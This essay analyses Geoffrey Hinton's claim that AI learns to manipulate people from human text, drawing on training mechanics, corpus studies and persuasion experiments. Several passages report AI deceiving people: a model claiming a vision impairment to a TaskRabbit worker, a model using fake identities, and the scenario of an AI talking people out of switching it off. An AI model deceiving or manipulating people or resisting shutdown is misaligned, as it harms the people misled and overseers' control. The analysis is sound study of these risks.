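# Does training on human text make AI expert at manipulating people?

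## Hinton's argument and what it assumes

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist whose research helped make modern AI possible. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In May 2023 he announced that he had left Google, and he began to warn publicly that AI might take control away from people. As part of that warning, he argues that AI systems will be very good at manipulating people because they have learned from everything people ever wrote, including all the novels and the works of Machiavelli, the Renaissance writer best known for advising princes on how to keep power.

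The systems Hinton is discussing, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are language models, which are programs trained to assign probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it, though accounts of it differ. Hinton tends not to distinguish between the two.

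### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. Hinton calls these numbers connection strengths. They start out random, so the model's output is gibberish at first. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton explained to Mounk how one could improve such a network by brute force. One could increase a single connection strength slightly, check on a few hundred examples whether the answers got better, keep the change if they did, and move on to the next connection. This would eventually work, but it would take billions of years. Backpropagation, the method Hinton helped to establish, uses calculus to compute which way every connection strength should move, all at once.

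For a language model, the examples are ordinary documents. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Backpropagation then adjusts the connections to make the word that actually follows in the document a little more probable next time. (The units are actually "tokens", which are often pieces of words.) Nobody has to mark the answers, so the model can train on a vast amount of text.

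On *The Diary of a CEO*, a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton said that someone who hears "fish and chips" learns very little from the word "chips", but learns much more from hearing "fish and cucumber". He was talking about brains, but the arithmetic for language models is similar. Suppose that after "fish and" a model gives "chips" a probability of 0.9 and "cucumber" 0.001. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.1 for "chips" and 6.9 for "cucumber", so training changes the model's connections much more in the second case.

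If writers follow "fish and" with "chips" nine times in ten, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives "chips" a probability of exactly 0.9. A model that gave it 0.99 would score worse. This first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, therefore rewards only matching human writers. A model that did this perfectly would be a faithful imitator, producing any text with the same probability as the human writers would.

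To produce text, a program draws one word at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next word. This process is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. Engineers can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, *T*. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If three candidate words have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to roughly 78, 20 and 2 percent. Sampling at a low temperature therefore picks the most probable words more often than the model's original probabilities would, so the output no longer faithfully imitates anybody.

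A model that has only been pretrained continues documents. If asked a question, it may well add three more, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns such a model into a usable assistant through further training on chosen examples, on people's ratings, or on rewards for getting something right. Hinton described the training on ratings in an interview on Neil deGrasse Tyson's podcast *StarTalk*, which The Singju Post transcribed. Companies pay people to put questions to the model and rate its answers, then train it to give badly rated answers less often. Hinton criticized the method, comparing it to fixing bugs one at a time in software known to be full of them. He also pointed out that anyone who gets hold of the model's connection strengths can quickly undo the training.

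Post-training matters to Hinton's argument about manipulation because it need not imitate human text. A reward can favour an answer that no human ever wrote. When a finished chatbot persuades someone, the skill may have come from pretraining or post-training, but Hinton attributes it to pretraining in his remarks about novels and Machiavelli.

### Two versions of the claim

Hinton has made two versions of the claim, sometimes in the same week. In the reading-alone version, a model is an expert manipulator because it has taken in everything people wrote. In the combined version, the model learns the techniques from reading, but it surpasses people at manipulation because it is more intelligent than they are. On the combined version, training on human text alone might produce a model that knows the techniques but uses them no better than an amateur, just as a mediocre chess player can memorise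 every book on the game and still lose to a grandmaster.

Hinton's earliest statements appeal to both AI's intelligence and its learning from people. On 2 May 2023, a CNN interviewer asked him how AI could kill people. Hinton answered that if it "gets to be much smarter than us", then "it'll be very good at manipulation because it will have learned that from us". He makes greater intelligence the condition for this skill and explains it by what AI learns from people. *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, has the fullest wording of this and other remarks from that spring.

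The next day he spoke by video to EmTech Digital, a conference run by *MIT Technology Review*. He said the models would have learned how to manipulate people "by reading all the novels that ever were and everything Machiavelli ...". He then repeated the condition: "if they're much smarter than us, they'll be very good at manipulating us". He compared the people being manipulated to two-year-olds. Brown included both the remark about novels and the condition in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. TRT World left out the condition and went straight from the remark about novels to his line about AI getting people to "pull levers", so its readers saw only the claim about reading. Cuts like this may well explain some of the confusion over what Hinton thinks.

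In a PBS interview on 5 May, which Bennett and Cuevas published as *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, Hinton said AI might manipulate people into giving it more power because "it's much smarter than us" and because it has read every novel, and Machiavelli. On Twitter the same day he gave only the first reason, asking how a sceptic planned to stop something "MUCH smarter than us" from manipulating its way into control.

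Hinton gave the version of the argument that relies on reading alone in October 2023, on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. CBS News published the transcript as *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023). The interviewer, Scott Pelley, asked why people could not simply turn a malevolent system off. Hinton replied that these systems would be very good at "convincing people" because they would have learned from every novel in existence, plus Machiavelli and "all the political connivances". He added, "They'll know how to do it." The reason he gave for the skill was reading, though a charitable viewer could also apply his remark from earlier in the programme that people may soon face things more intelligent than themselves.

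Hinton put it more starkly in 2025, in a clip that was circulating on Reddit by early September. He said that AI had "learned all those manipulative skills just from trying to predict the next word". TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation* and Storyboard18's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns real threat not killer robots* are both based on the clip, so they lack the context of the original interview. The word "just" makes this his clearest statement that AI learned manipulation from reading alone. But in the same clip he tied being *better* than people to being "smarter emotionally than us", which again combines reading with intelligence. He also cited studies of what happens when the persuader can see a person's Facebook page. In remarks to CNBC, quoted in Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton*, he made superiority at persuasion depend on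 intelligence and did not mention books.

In the *StarTalk* interview, which was out by early March 2026, Hinton said that present AIs are "almost as good as a person" at persuading and manipulating, and will overtake people. But he also explained why learning from human text would not make them better than people. Early neural-network programs for the board game Go learned by copying experts' moves, and "you'll never get much better than the GO experts like that". He said that predicting the next word in human documents is the same sort of exercise. AlphaGo surpassed the experts by playing against itself.

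That is very hard to reconcile with "just from trying to predict the next word" if the skills are supposed to exceed ours. Hinton's solution for language is reasoning, in which a model checks its beliefs against one another and fixes the contradictions it finds, without any new human text. This might make a model a good deal smarter. Whether it would make the model more persuasive is less clear, because checking for consistency doesn't show whether a listener was persuaded in the way that the end of a Go game shows who won.

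Later in 2026, Hinton's public warnings relied on AI's intelligence. In August he told a Las Vegas conference that people will not keep control of AI by "just outthinking them" (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). The day before, Britain's AI Security Institute had disclosed that an Anthropic model, unprompted, had used fake identities to deceive real people. In October, Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). In November he told CNN that people have no experience of dealing with things smarter than themselves (Tom's Guide, *'We would have been better off never developing it'*). Across all these statements, the fairer reading is that he believes the version of the argument that combines reading human text with intelligence. The version based on reading alone appears mostly in short answers and clips.

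### The four premises

Set out in steps, the argument needs four things to be true:

1. Human writing holds a great deal of manipulation.
2. Learning to predict that writing teaches the skill of manipulating, and not only facts about it.
3. The skill is not capped at the level of the average human writer, or of the best one.
4. What the model learns is manipulation, and not only persuasion.

Hinton also concludes that such an AI could talk people out of switching it off. He argues separately that it would try to, because a system that can set its own subgoals will learn that more control helps with nearly all of them.

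Few people would dispute premise 1, but Hinton has changed his examples of which writing matters, and perhaps his mind. In 2023 he named novels and Machiavelli, which largely describe manipulation. In the 2025 clip he named "all the documents on the web", because "people do a lot of manipulation". An advertisement or a swindler's begging letter is itself manipulation, and a model that learns to continue such a letter is practising it.

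Hinton supports premise 2 with a general argument, which he gave on *60 Minutes*, that predicting the next word really accurately takes understanding. To predict well what a con man in a novel will say next to a widow, for example, it helps to have some grasp of what she believes, wants and has begun to suspect. Hinton's evidence that models have this sort of grasp was a riddle about house painting. Some rooms are white, some blue and some yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and all the rooms must be white in two years. On one occasion GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, told him to paint the blue rooms yellow. On *60 Minutes* it told him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. Both answers work and are evidence of reasoning about paint, but inferring skill with people from them takes a further step.

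Hinton does not think that a model always has the feelings its words express. In October 2026 he discussed AI agents that had got past the limits set by their makers and exchanged exclamations like "oh my God". He told *The Guardian*, in an interview that Ajker Patrika reported in Bengali, that the agents did not mean it and were only imitating words that people had said. This may not matter much for manipulation, since a sad letter can move its reader even if the writer was not sad.

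The two versions differ on premise 3. The reading-alone version has to get better-than-human skill out of human text, and Hinton's comparisons point both ways. At EmTech he compared a doctor who has seen a thousand patients with one who has seen a hundred million and would notice trends that are invisible in the smaller sample. By analogy, no swindler has read every swindle, but the model comes close. The Go comparison points the other way. Which comparison fits depends on what training rewards, and pretraining rewards predicting what the writer wrote, whether or not it worked on the reader. The combined version avoids this problem by bringing in intelligence from elsewhere, but it needs an explanation of how general intelligence turns into skill at moving people, since plenty of very clever humans lack that skill.

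Hinton's wording obscures premise 4. He said "convincing" to Pelley, "manipulating" at EmTech, and both "persuading" and "manipulating" in a single sentence on *StarTalk*. But a model could be very good at convincing people by telling them true and relevant things they had not known, and that should not be called manipulation. Evidence that models persuade well therefore does not settle whether premise 4 is true.

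### Who agrees, and on what grounds

Much of the early reaction to Hinton did not address these premises. Yoshua Bengio told the Associated Press in May 2023 that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, but his own main worry was people using the models for disinformation and cyberattacks. Among the critics in the same TRT World report, Aidan Gomez, a co-inventor of the transformer design that language models use, criticized a scenario about nuclear weapons for its "extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning". Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google's AI ethics team, objected that Hinton was overlooking harms that AI was already causing. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed Hinton's predictions entirely in October 2026. Someone could accept all these criticisms and still think that a model learns manipulation from text.

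Tyson reached Hinton's conclusion through a different argument. He used to think that people could keep a dangerous AI locked in a box. Then he imagined it telling him that it had found a cure for a sick relative's disease and needed to be let out to inform the doctors. If the AI said this convincingly, he would open the box, whether or not it was true. The AI would only need to know what a person cares about, not to have learned from Machiavelli. And if the cure were real, the AI would arguably have persuaded Tyson without manipulating him.

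The journalist Robert Wright comes closer to Hinton's own reasoning. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Wright (2026) argues that the ability to model other minds emerged from next-word training without anybody designing it in. He cites the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who found that GPT-3 correctly answered 40% of classic test questions about other people's beliefs and GPT-4 answered 95%. Those questions have right answers, so they test knowledge of minds more than skill in influencing them. Another example is better evidence for premise 2. In a 2023 test, a model was recruiting a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Wright relies on experiments to support the claim that models are *more*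 persuasive than people, and doesn't try to derive it from what they read.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued with Hinton for decades, was an early critic. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, he added himself to the CBS transcript as a third speaker. He denied that the models understood what they said or were reliably intelligent, and he called the house-painting riddle a case of confirmation bias because the programme showed none of the riddles on which models fail. But he wrote that Hinton was "totally right" about the novels and Machiavelli. Current systems do not understand Machiavelli, he argued, but "they don't have to, if they parrot the right bits of text". He wanted laws requiring machines to disclose that they are machines.

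So Marcus accepts the danger but rejects Hinton's reason for it. He argued that prediction does not require understanding, because with a large enough database one can do a half-decent job by finding the most similar sentence and repeating whatever came after it. He said he could do this in Ancient Greek without knowing any Greek. He conceded that language models do more than look things up. His argument counts against Hinton's claim that a predictor *has to* understand, at least for middling predictions, but Hinton was talking about very accurate ones. Marcus's examples of failure, such as a chatbot's answer that two kilograms of feathers weigh less than one kilogram of bricks, also come from the models of 2023. By the time of the *StarTalk* interview, Hinton could mention models that win gold medals in mathematics.

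An AI that only parroted human text could still do a good deal of harm, since human swindlers make money working from scripts. But its best lines would all come from other people, so Marcus's account supports a competent manipulator and gives no reason to expect a superhuman one. Experiments can test this account, because a persuader that only looked things up should open well and then flounder when the other person raised an objection that wasn't in the database.

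## What human writing teaches about influencing people

A model can learn about influence from three kinds of human writing, and it learns something different from predicting each. The first kind describes manipulation, and includes Machiavelli's *The Prince*, manuals of sales psychology and novels with a schemer in them. The second tries to influence its reader, and includes swindlers' emails, advertisements, campaign speeches and most arguments on forums. The third records the outcome of an attempt, such as a forum comment conceding an argument. Hinton has mentioned the first kind and, more recently, the second. He hasn't mentioned the third, although it would be the most useful for learning what works.

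### How much of the web tries to influence people

Novels are probably a small part of a model's training data. Early training collections combined a few named sources, such as Wikipedia, Reddit and a set of books. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Organize the Web* that leading models now rely overwhelmingly on pages crawled from the web, and that recent collections come with no summary of their contents.

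Linguists can fill some of that gap by sorting web pages into registers, or broad types of writing. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, ran an automatic classifier over a public corpus for training language models. In the English part, advertisements and commercial sites made up 10.8%, opinion 5.4%, forum discussion 6.5% and narrative 18.1%. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) reports about 421 billion tokens of advertising and commercial text in a less heavily cleaned version of the same corpus. A person reading eight hours a day would take around 7,000 years to get through it. That version also has 545 billion tokens of narrative, but about three quarters of that is news.

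The proportions depend on where the pages come from. Promotion makes up 12–20% of the Slovenian, Croatian and Bulgarian collections in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026). *Know thy corpus!* (2020) compared a general crawl of British sites with OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The British crawl had considerably more advertising, and OpenWebText leaned towards argument. Engineers also filter crawled pages before training, for example by keeping those that a small model rates as educational, which probably removes much of the advertising.

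None of these studies counted manipulation. Their categories don't separate it from other writing, since an honest price list would be classed as advertising and a cult leader's memoir as narrative. Premise 1 still looks safe, because a model trains on so many attempts at influence that even a small fraction of them would be a large number of manipulative examples.

### Records of what worked

The best-known collection of outcomes from attempts to persuade people is ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum that started in 2013 and had over 3 million users by March 2023, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023). Someone posts an opinion with at least 500 characters of reasoning and invites others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster replies with the Greek letter delta and explains why.

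The delta comes after the argument that earned it. A model predicting the thread word by word therefore has to estimate whether the argument will succeed, and training corrects the estimate. This is the closest pretraining comes to the feedback a Go program gets from winning or losing a game. But deltas are rare. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) covers 20,626 discussions containing about 1.26 million posts and comments. Most of the discussions ended without a delta, and those that had any averaged 1.5, so the collection can't have many more than 15,000 deltas.

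Even when we know which replies changed someone's mind, it is hard to tell why. Tan and colleagues paired similar replies to the same post, only one of which had won a delta, and trained programs to pick the winner. A program that compared the wording of the reply with that of the original post was right 65.1% of the time. One that used only the words in the replies was right 59.6% of the time, and guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. Winning replies tended to use different words from the original post, include links and avoid very intense language. Factors outside the text also mattered. In busy discussions, the first two challengers were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth.

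Another problem for Hinton's argument is that ChangeMyView mostly records fair persuasion. Its posters accept that they may be wrong, and its moderators enforce rules meant to keep the discussion in good faith. Victims of swindlers don't award them deltas. They do describe what fooled them, in court testimony and on consumer forums, but only after they discover the deception.

### What text leaves out

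Much manipulation is never written down. A man who cuts his wife off from her friends may do it over ten years, by sulking after she sees them and being charming when she stays at home. There is no transcript of this, and a transcript would lose the tone and the silences. The spoken register in Myntti and colleagues' corpus has only 32 billion tokens, and it consists of material such as interviews and speeches, in which people are talking for an audience.

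Researchers who study manipulation face the same shortage. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources of earlier datasets on manipulation and persuasion, including film dialogue, reality television, courtroom transcripts and conversations generated by language models. Most of these datasets don't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

The training data includes failed attempts to influence people, but usually nothing in it distinguishes a begging letter that every recipient deleted from one that raised a fortune. How often a message appears is some evidence of whether it works, because swindlers and advertisers reuse what pays. However, engineers routinely remove duplicate documents from training data, which loses part of that evidence. The scam letters that people post online may also be biased towards failures, since whoever posts one has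 usually recognised it as a scam.

In fiction, a trick succeeds because the author decides it does. Iago destroys Othello's marriage with some hints and a handkerchief. Othello questions his wife's attendant, who vouches for her honesty, but Shakespeare has him dismiss what she says. Authors have to keep their stories believable, so novels are decent evidence of what people find plausible when they watch someone else being fooled, which is different from evidence of what would fool them. Fiction probably teaches more about motives, such as why a jealous man might want to believe the worst, than about which words persuade people.

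### Knowing that and knowing how

A model that had learned every fact in the literature on manipulation would have what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called knowing that, which he distinguished from knowing how, the ability to do something. In 1949 he argued that knowing how cannot be defined in terms of knowing that, and *Knowledge as Code* (2026) applies this passage to software. *Enaction for QBists* (2024) gives the example that being able to describe to a child how to ride a bicycle is different from being able to ride one. Some philosophers, called intellectualists, disagree with Ryle and hold that knowing how is a form of knowing that (*Beyond knowing that* (2016) names Stanley and Williamson as examples). But both sides can agree that someone might memorise a book on persuasion and still be bad at persuading people.

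Hinton could reasonably reply that a model learning to continue begging letters, unlike someone reading about cycling, is practising in the medium it will use, which is text, and on more examples than any human writer could get through. This fits the proposal by Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, that language models have "instrumental knowledge", a set of abilities. The model also wouldn't need to be able to state what it knows. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, and that there is preliminary evidence that some have.

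I think, as Hinton's critics might, that the reply works for writing but only partly for manipulating. The model practises producing the letter a swindler would have written. The swindler's skill also includes choosing whom to write to, noticing when the target is losing interest, and dropping a story that isn't working. Ryle thought that having a skill involved being ready to detect and correct one's lapses, and in pretraining the only lapse is a badly predicted word. Forum threads and published letters do contain replies, so the model gets some practice at the back-and-forth, but it never sends a letter of its own and finds out what happened.

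It is also hard in practice to tell which sort of knowledge a model has. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that language models can have one sort without the other, and that fluent explanations hide this. A chatbot's excellent essay on how confidence tricks work is therefore poor evidence that it could carry one out.

### Do models know what moves people?

Better evidence comes from asking models to predict experiments. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues gathered 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. For example, some participants might read a message about a policy while others read nothing, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. The researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions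 of imaginary Americans, showed it the same messages and questions, and asked how these people would respond. They used the difference between its average answers for the two groups as its prediction of the effect.

GPT-4's predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship), matching or beating human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data, so GPT-4 can't just have memorized the results.

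However, a correlation does not measure whether predictions are the right size. If three messages move opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the true effect. GPT-4's predictions were also about twice as large as the true effects, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz on the version that *Nature* published in July 2026. Human forecasters exaggerated in the same way. GPT-4 was also much less accurate on 15 large studies that included field experiments.

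Someone choosing between messages mainly needs the ranking, though, and GPT-4 got that right. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, warns that predicting people's responses is different from understanding them. But he also points out that the researchers tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's willingness to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts might still help somebody pick the most damaging one, and for that it makes little difference whether the model understands anything.

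This is good evidence that models absorb what moves people on average, but weaker evidence that reading is enough. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared two models' forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, about the same as those of 119 human experts (0.87), while the earlier GPT-3.5's correlated at 0.07. GPT-3.5 had also been trained on an enormous amount of human text, so the difference must lie largely in how much each model learned from its training. That favours Hinton's combined version, in which a model needs intelligence as well as reading.

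Records of outcomes seem to help as well. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies outside the training data, their strongest model's predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 36% better. The size of this gain suggests that the models had not learned everything about how people respond from ordinary pretraining.

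### From the average person to a particular one

A manipulator usually has to influence one person, and models have been worse at predicting individuals than groups. GPT-4 predicted the average questionnaire answers of 600 people, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.85, but not how individuals differed (TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions*). Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that "digital twins", models set up to answer as a specific person would, do not yet reproduce that person's views. More information about the person can help. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a project that gave models two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The models then reproduced those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people did when asked again two weeks later. Few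 targets of manipulation will have given such an interview, but a regular chatbot user may reveal as much over a year.

Shen and colleagues tested something closer to manipulation. Each of 1,035 people in the US and Britain chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conditions GPT-4o had a hidden aim, for example to make the user more dependent on it. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four models then predicted the second rating from the transcript and the first rating.

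The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, but its predictions accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between people. Its typical error was 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average change for everyone. The models also had the participants' replies, which a manipulator planning the conversation would not have. Adding demographic details and personality scores clearly helped only one of the four models. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better.

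In the same study, Shen and colleagues also had GPT-4o apply several existing tests for manipulative tactics to all the conversations. Whether it found such tactics was almost unrelated to how far the person's belief moved. For a test developed on film dialogue, the correlation was −0.02. A rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5 tracked belief change better than these tests, but the correlation was still only 0.14.

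GPT-4 scored 95% on the classic tests of reasoning about other minds, but those tests describe the whole situation in writing. In a live conversation, a persuader has to guess what someone believes from a few typed sentences, decide what to say about it, and guess again when the person changes the subject. GPT-4o, a later model, did only slightly better than guessing the average, which suggests that success on the tests does not automatically carry over to live conversation.

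### Would a model trained without such texts be a worse manipulator?

If models learn to manipulate from manipulative writing, then removing that writing from their training data should make them worse at it. No published experiment appears to have tested this by filtering manipulative text out of pretraining data and then measuring how well the model influences people. A few similar experiments offer some evidence.

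Myntti and colleagues trained small models, each on a single register, or kind of text. The model trained on advertising and commercial sites did poorly on every test, including SIQA, which asks about social situations. Models trained on narrative and on opinion did well on SIQA, although no model improved on it by more than about 3 percentage points during training. Advertising may therefore teach a model rather little about people, even though it is written to influence them. But Myntti and colleagues did not test how well the advertising model could sell things, and it might have beaten the others at that.

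Wettig and colleagues' results are weak evidence for the same conclusion. When they selected training pages for educational value, their model's score on easy science questions rose from 62.2 to 71.9, while its SIQA score fell from 49.9 to 47.9. The pages the filter removed may have been slightly more useful for understanding people than the ones it kept. But two points is a small drop, and the filter removed many things besides attempts at influence.

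*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained without text related to biological threats lacked the dangerous knowledge, even after later attempts to restore it. Filtering out toxic or generally harmful text has not given the same lasting protection against toxic output or attempts to comply with harmful requests. The paper tentatively suggests that this is because filtering works best on specific scientific knowledge.

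Manipulation looks more like toxicity than like virology in this respect. Instructions for growing a pathogen appear in a limited set of technical documents, and a model is unlikely to work them out from unrelated text. Information about what makes people feel guilty, flattered or afraid of missing out appears almost everywhere, including in texts that no sensible filter would remove. A nurse who knows what will calm a frightened patient also has a fair idea of what would make the fear worse.

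*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that filtering out discussion of AI added only marginal benefits to training on positive examples. The filtering targeted discussion of AI rather than manipulative writing. Post-training lowered the models' scores for the "Dark Triad" personality traits (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism), but these scores reflect inclination more than ability, so a model could become less inclined to manipulate people and still be good at it when asked.

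So deleting Machiavelli and the sales manuals from the training data would probably achieve little, especially since anyone could paste the relevant chapter into a conversation with the model. Deleting advertisements, scam letters and political arguments might do more, because the model would lose practice as well as information. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a small model on persuasive text, which adds such practice, moderately increased the attitude change it produced.

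A proper test could use existing register labels, which mark text as advertising, opinion, forum discussion and so on. Researchers could train two models of the same size on the same number of tokens, exclude those three registers from one model's training data, and have both models talk to people who rate their own beliefs before and after. If both models changed people's beliefs equally, Hinton could still be right that AI is good at manipulation, but he would be wrong about which documents it learned from.

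## Whether copying human text caps a model at the human average

Hinton's remark about Go programs that copied experts is a version of a common objection that a model trained to copy people can't become better than people. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, says that a model that imitates its demonstrators perfectly will match them but not surpass them, however many examples it sees.

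Some people who make this objection put the cap at the average human, and others put it at the best one. The difference matters a great deal for manipulation, because a model only as good as the best swindler alive would still be dangerous if it could hold a million conversations at once.

### Why a faithful copy can't beat the best writer

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the objection. "Transcendence" here means that a model scores higher than the best of the sources it was trained to imitate, and Proposition 1 gives conditions under which this can't happen.

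Suppose that *k* writers produce all the training data. Let *x* be a situation, such as a particular reader and what the letter should ask for, and let *y* be a letter. Writer *i* produces letter *y* in situation *x* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*). Each time, chance decides which writer does the writing, and all of them are equally likely. The probability of finding letter *y* in the data is then the average of the writers' probabilities:

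*f*(*y*|*x*) = [*f*₁(*y*|*x*) + … + *f*ₖ(*y*|*x*)] / *k*

Since pretraining rewards matching the real frequencies, a model with unlimited data and enough flexibility to fit anything ends up at exactly this average.

Now score each letter 1 if it persuades the reader and 0 if it doesn't. A writer's success rate, *R*, is the probability of each letter times its score, added up over all the letters and averaged over the situations. If a letter becomes half as probable, it contributes half as much to the total. Averaging the writers' probabilities therefore averages their success rates too:

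*R*(model) = [*R*₁ + … + *R*ₖ] / *k*

An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so the model can't beat the best writer.

For example, suppose three writers persuade 10%, 20% and 60% of their readers. If a model that copies them faithfully writes 300 letters, about 100 will be in each writer's style, and those will persuade 10, 20 and 60 readers, for a total of 90, or 30%. The model persuades half as often as the third writer but more often than the other two. Where a few people are much more persuasive than the rest, even a model that only matched the mean would be more persuasive than most of the people it learned from.

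On the web, writers don't contribute equally. If the third writer produced only a tenth of the text and the others split the rest, the copy would persuade 19.5% of readers, slightly fewer than the second writer. The mean is taken over text rather than people, so prolific writers, such as spammers, count for more. The proof still works with unequal shares, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it.

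The proof requires the copy to be faithful, and low-temperature sampling breaks that condition (Zhang and colleagues used it to make a chess program play better than every player it had learned from). The proof also requires each writer's share to be the same in every situation, which stops being true as soon as a model has a prompt. Zhang and colleagues note that without this assumption a model might beat its best source, but they leave the analysis to future work.

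### How a prompt changes who is being copied

The words in a prompt are evidence about who is writing. Suppose a letter opens with a sentence that the third writer is 20 times as likely to use as either of the others. The three were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that the third is writing is now 20/22, or about 91%, and a faithful model will continue in that writer's manner that often. If the opening doesn't itself affect how persuasive the letters are, the model's success rate rises from 30% to about 56%. With the same connection strengths, an equally typical opening from the first writer would lower it to about 13%.

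*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates this on a small scale. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, without author labels, and then used it to generate new ones. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A simple classifier identified the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to its average value for A-type articles, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

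The network had learned the whole range of authors and wrote as one of them at a time. People who say that a model can only produce "the average of human text" are confusing a distribution with its mean. A fair die averages 3.5 but never lands on it. Similarly, the model that persuades 30% of readers on average writes, one time in three, like someone who persuades 60%. The 30% figure applies only when someone gives the model no hint of what they want and sends the first letter it produces.

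Chess gives a cleaner test than ordinary text because chess games come with the players' ratings, while text rarely comes with a label for the writer's skill. The chess model Maia-2 predicts which move a human player with a given rating will make. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected over a million positions in which the model blunders when given a low rating and finds the best move when given a high one. In these positions, changing only the rating given to the model raised how often it chose the best move from 14% with ratings below 1200 to 89% with ratings from 1800 to 1999. They chose positions where the rating makes a difference, so the gap in ordinary play will be smaller.

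Researchers can also change how well a chess model plays by altering its internal activity. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a pattern of this activity that corresponds to the players' skill. Adding the pattern multiplied one model's win rate against a weak chess program by 2.6, and subtracting it made the model play worse. Adding far too much made the model produce illegal moves and random characters.

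Telling a chatbot to be an expert is a less effective way to steer it. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared answers to 1,140 questions with and without instructions to act as one of 38 kinds of expert. The instructions helped with requests for advice, and in medicine and psychology. Plain prompts did better on explanatory questions in finance, law, science and technology. Overall, the expert role changed the character of the answers more than it raised the model's ability. This may be because post-training has already pushed chatbots towards sounding like competent professionals, so telling them to be experts adds little.

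Further training on one excellent writer's work can lead expert readers to prefer a chatbot's writing to that of trained human writers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked graduates of top American writing programmes and three chatbots to write short passages in the style of famous authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. When the chatbots had only instructions and a few examples, 28 expert readers strongly preferred the humans' writing, with odds of nearly eight to one on quality. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of one author at a time, for 30 of the authors. The expert readers favoured these AI passages, with an estimated 58% probability of choosing them for quality and 74% for faithfulness to the author's style.

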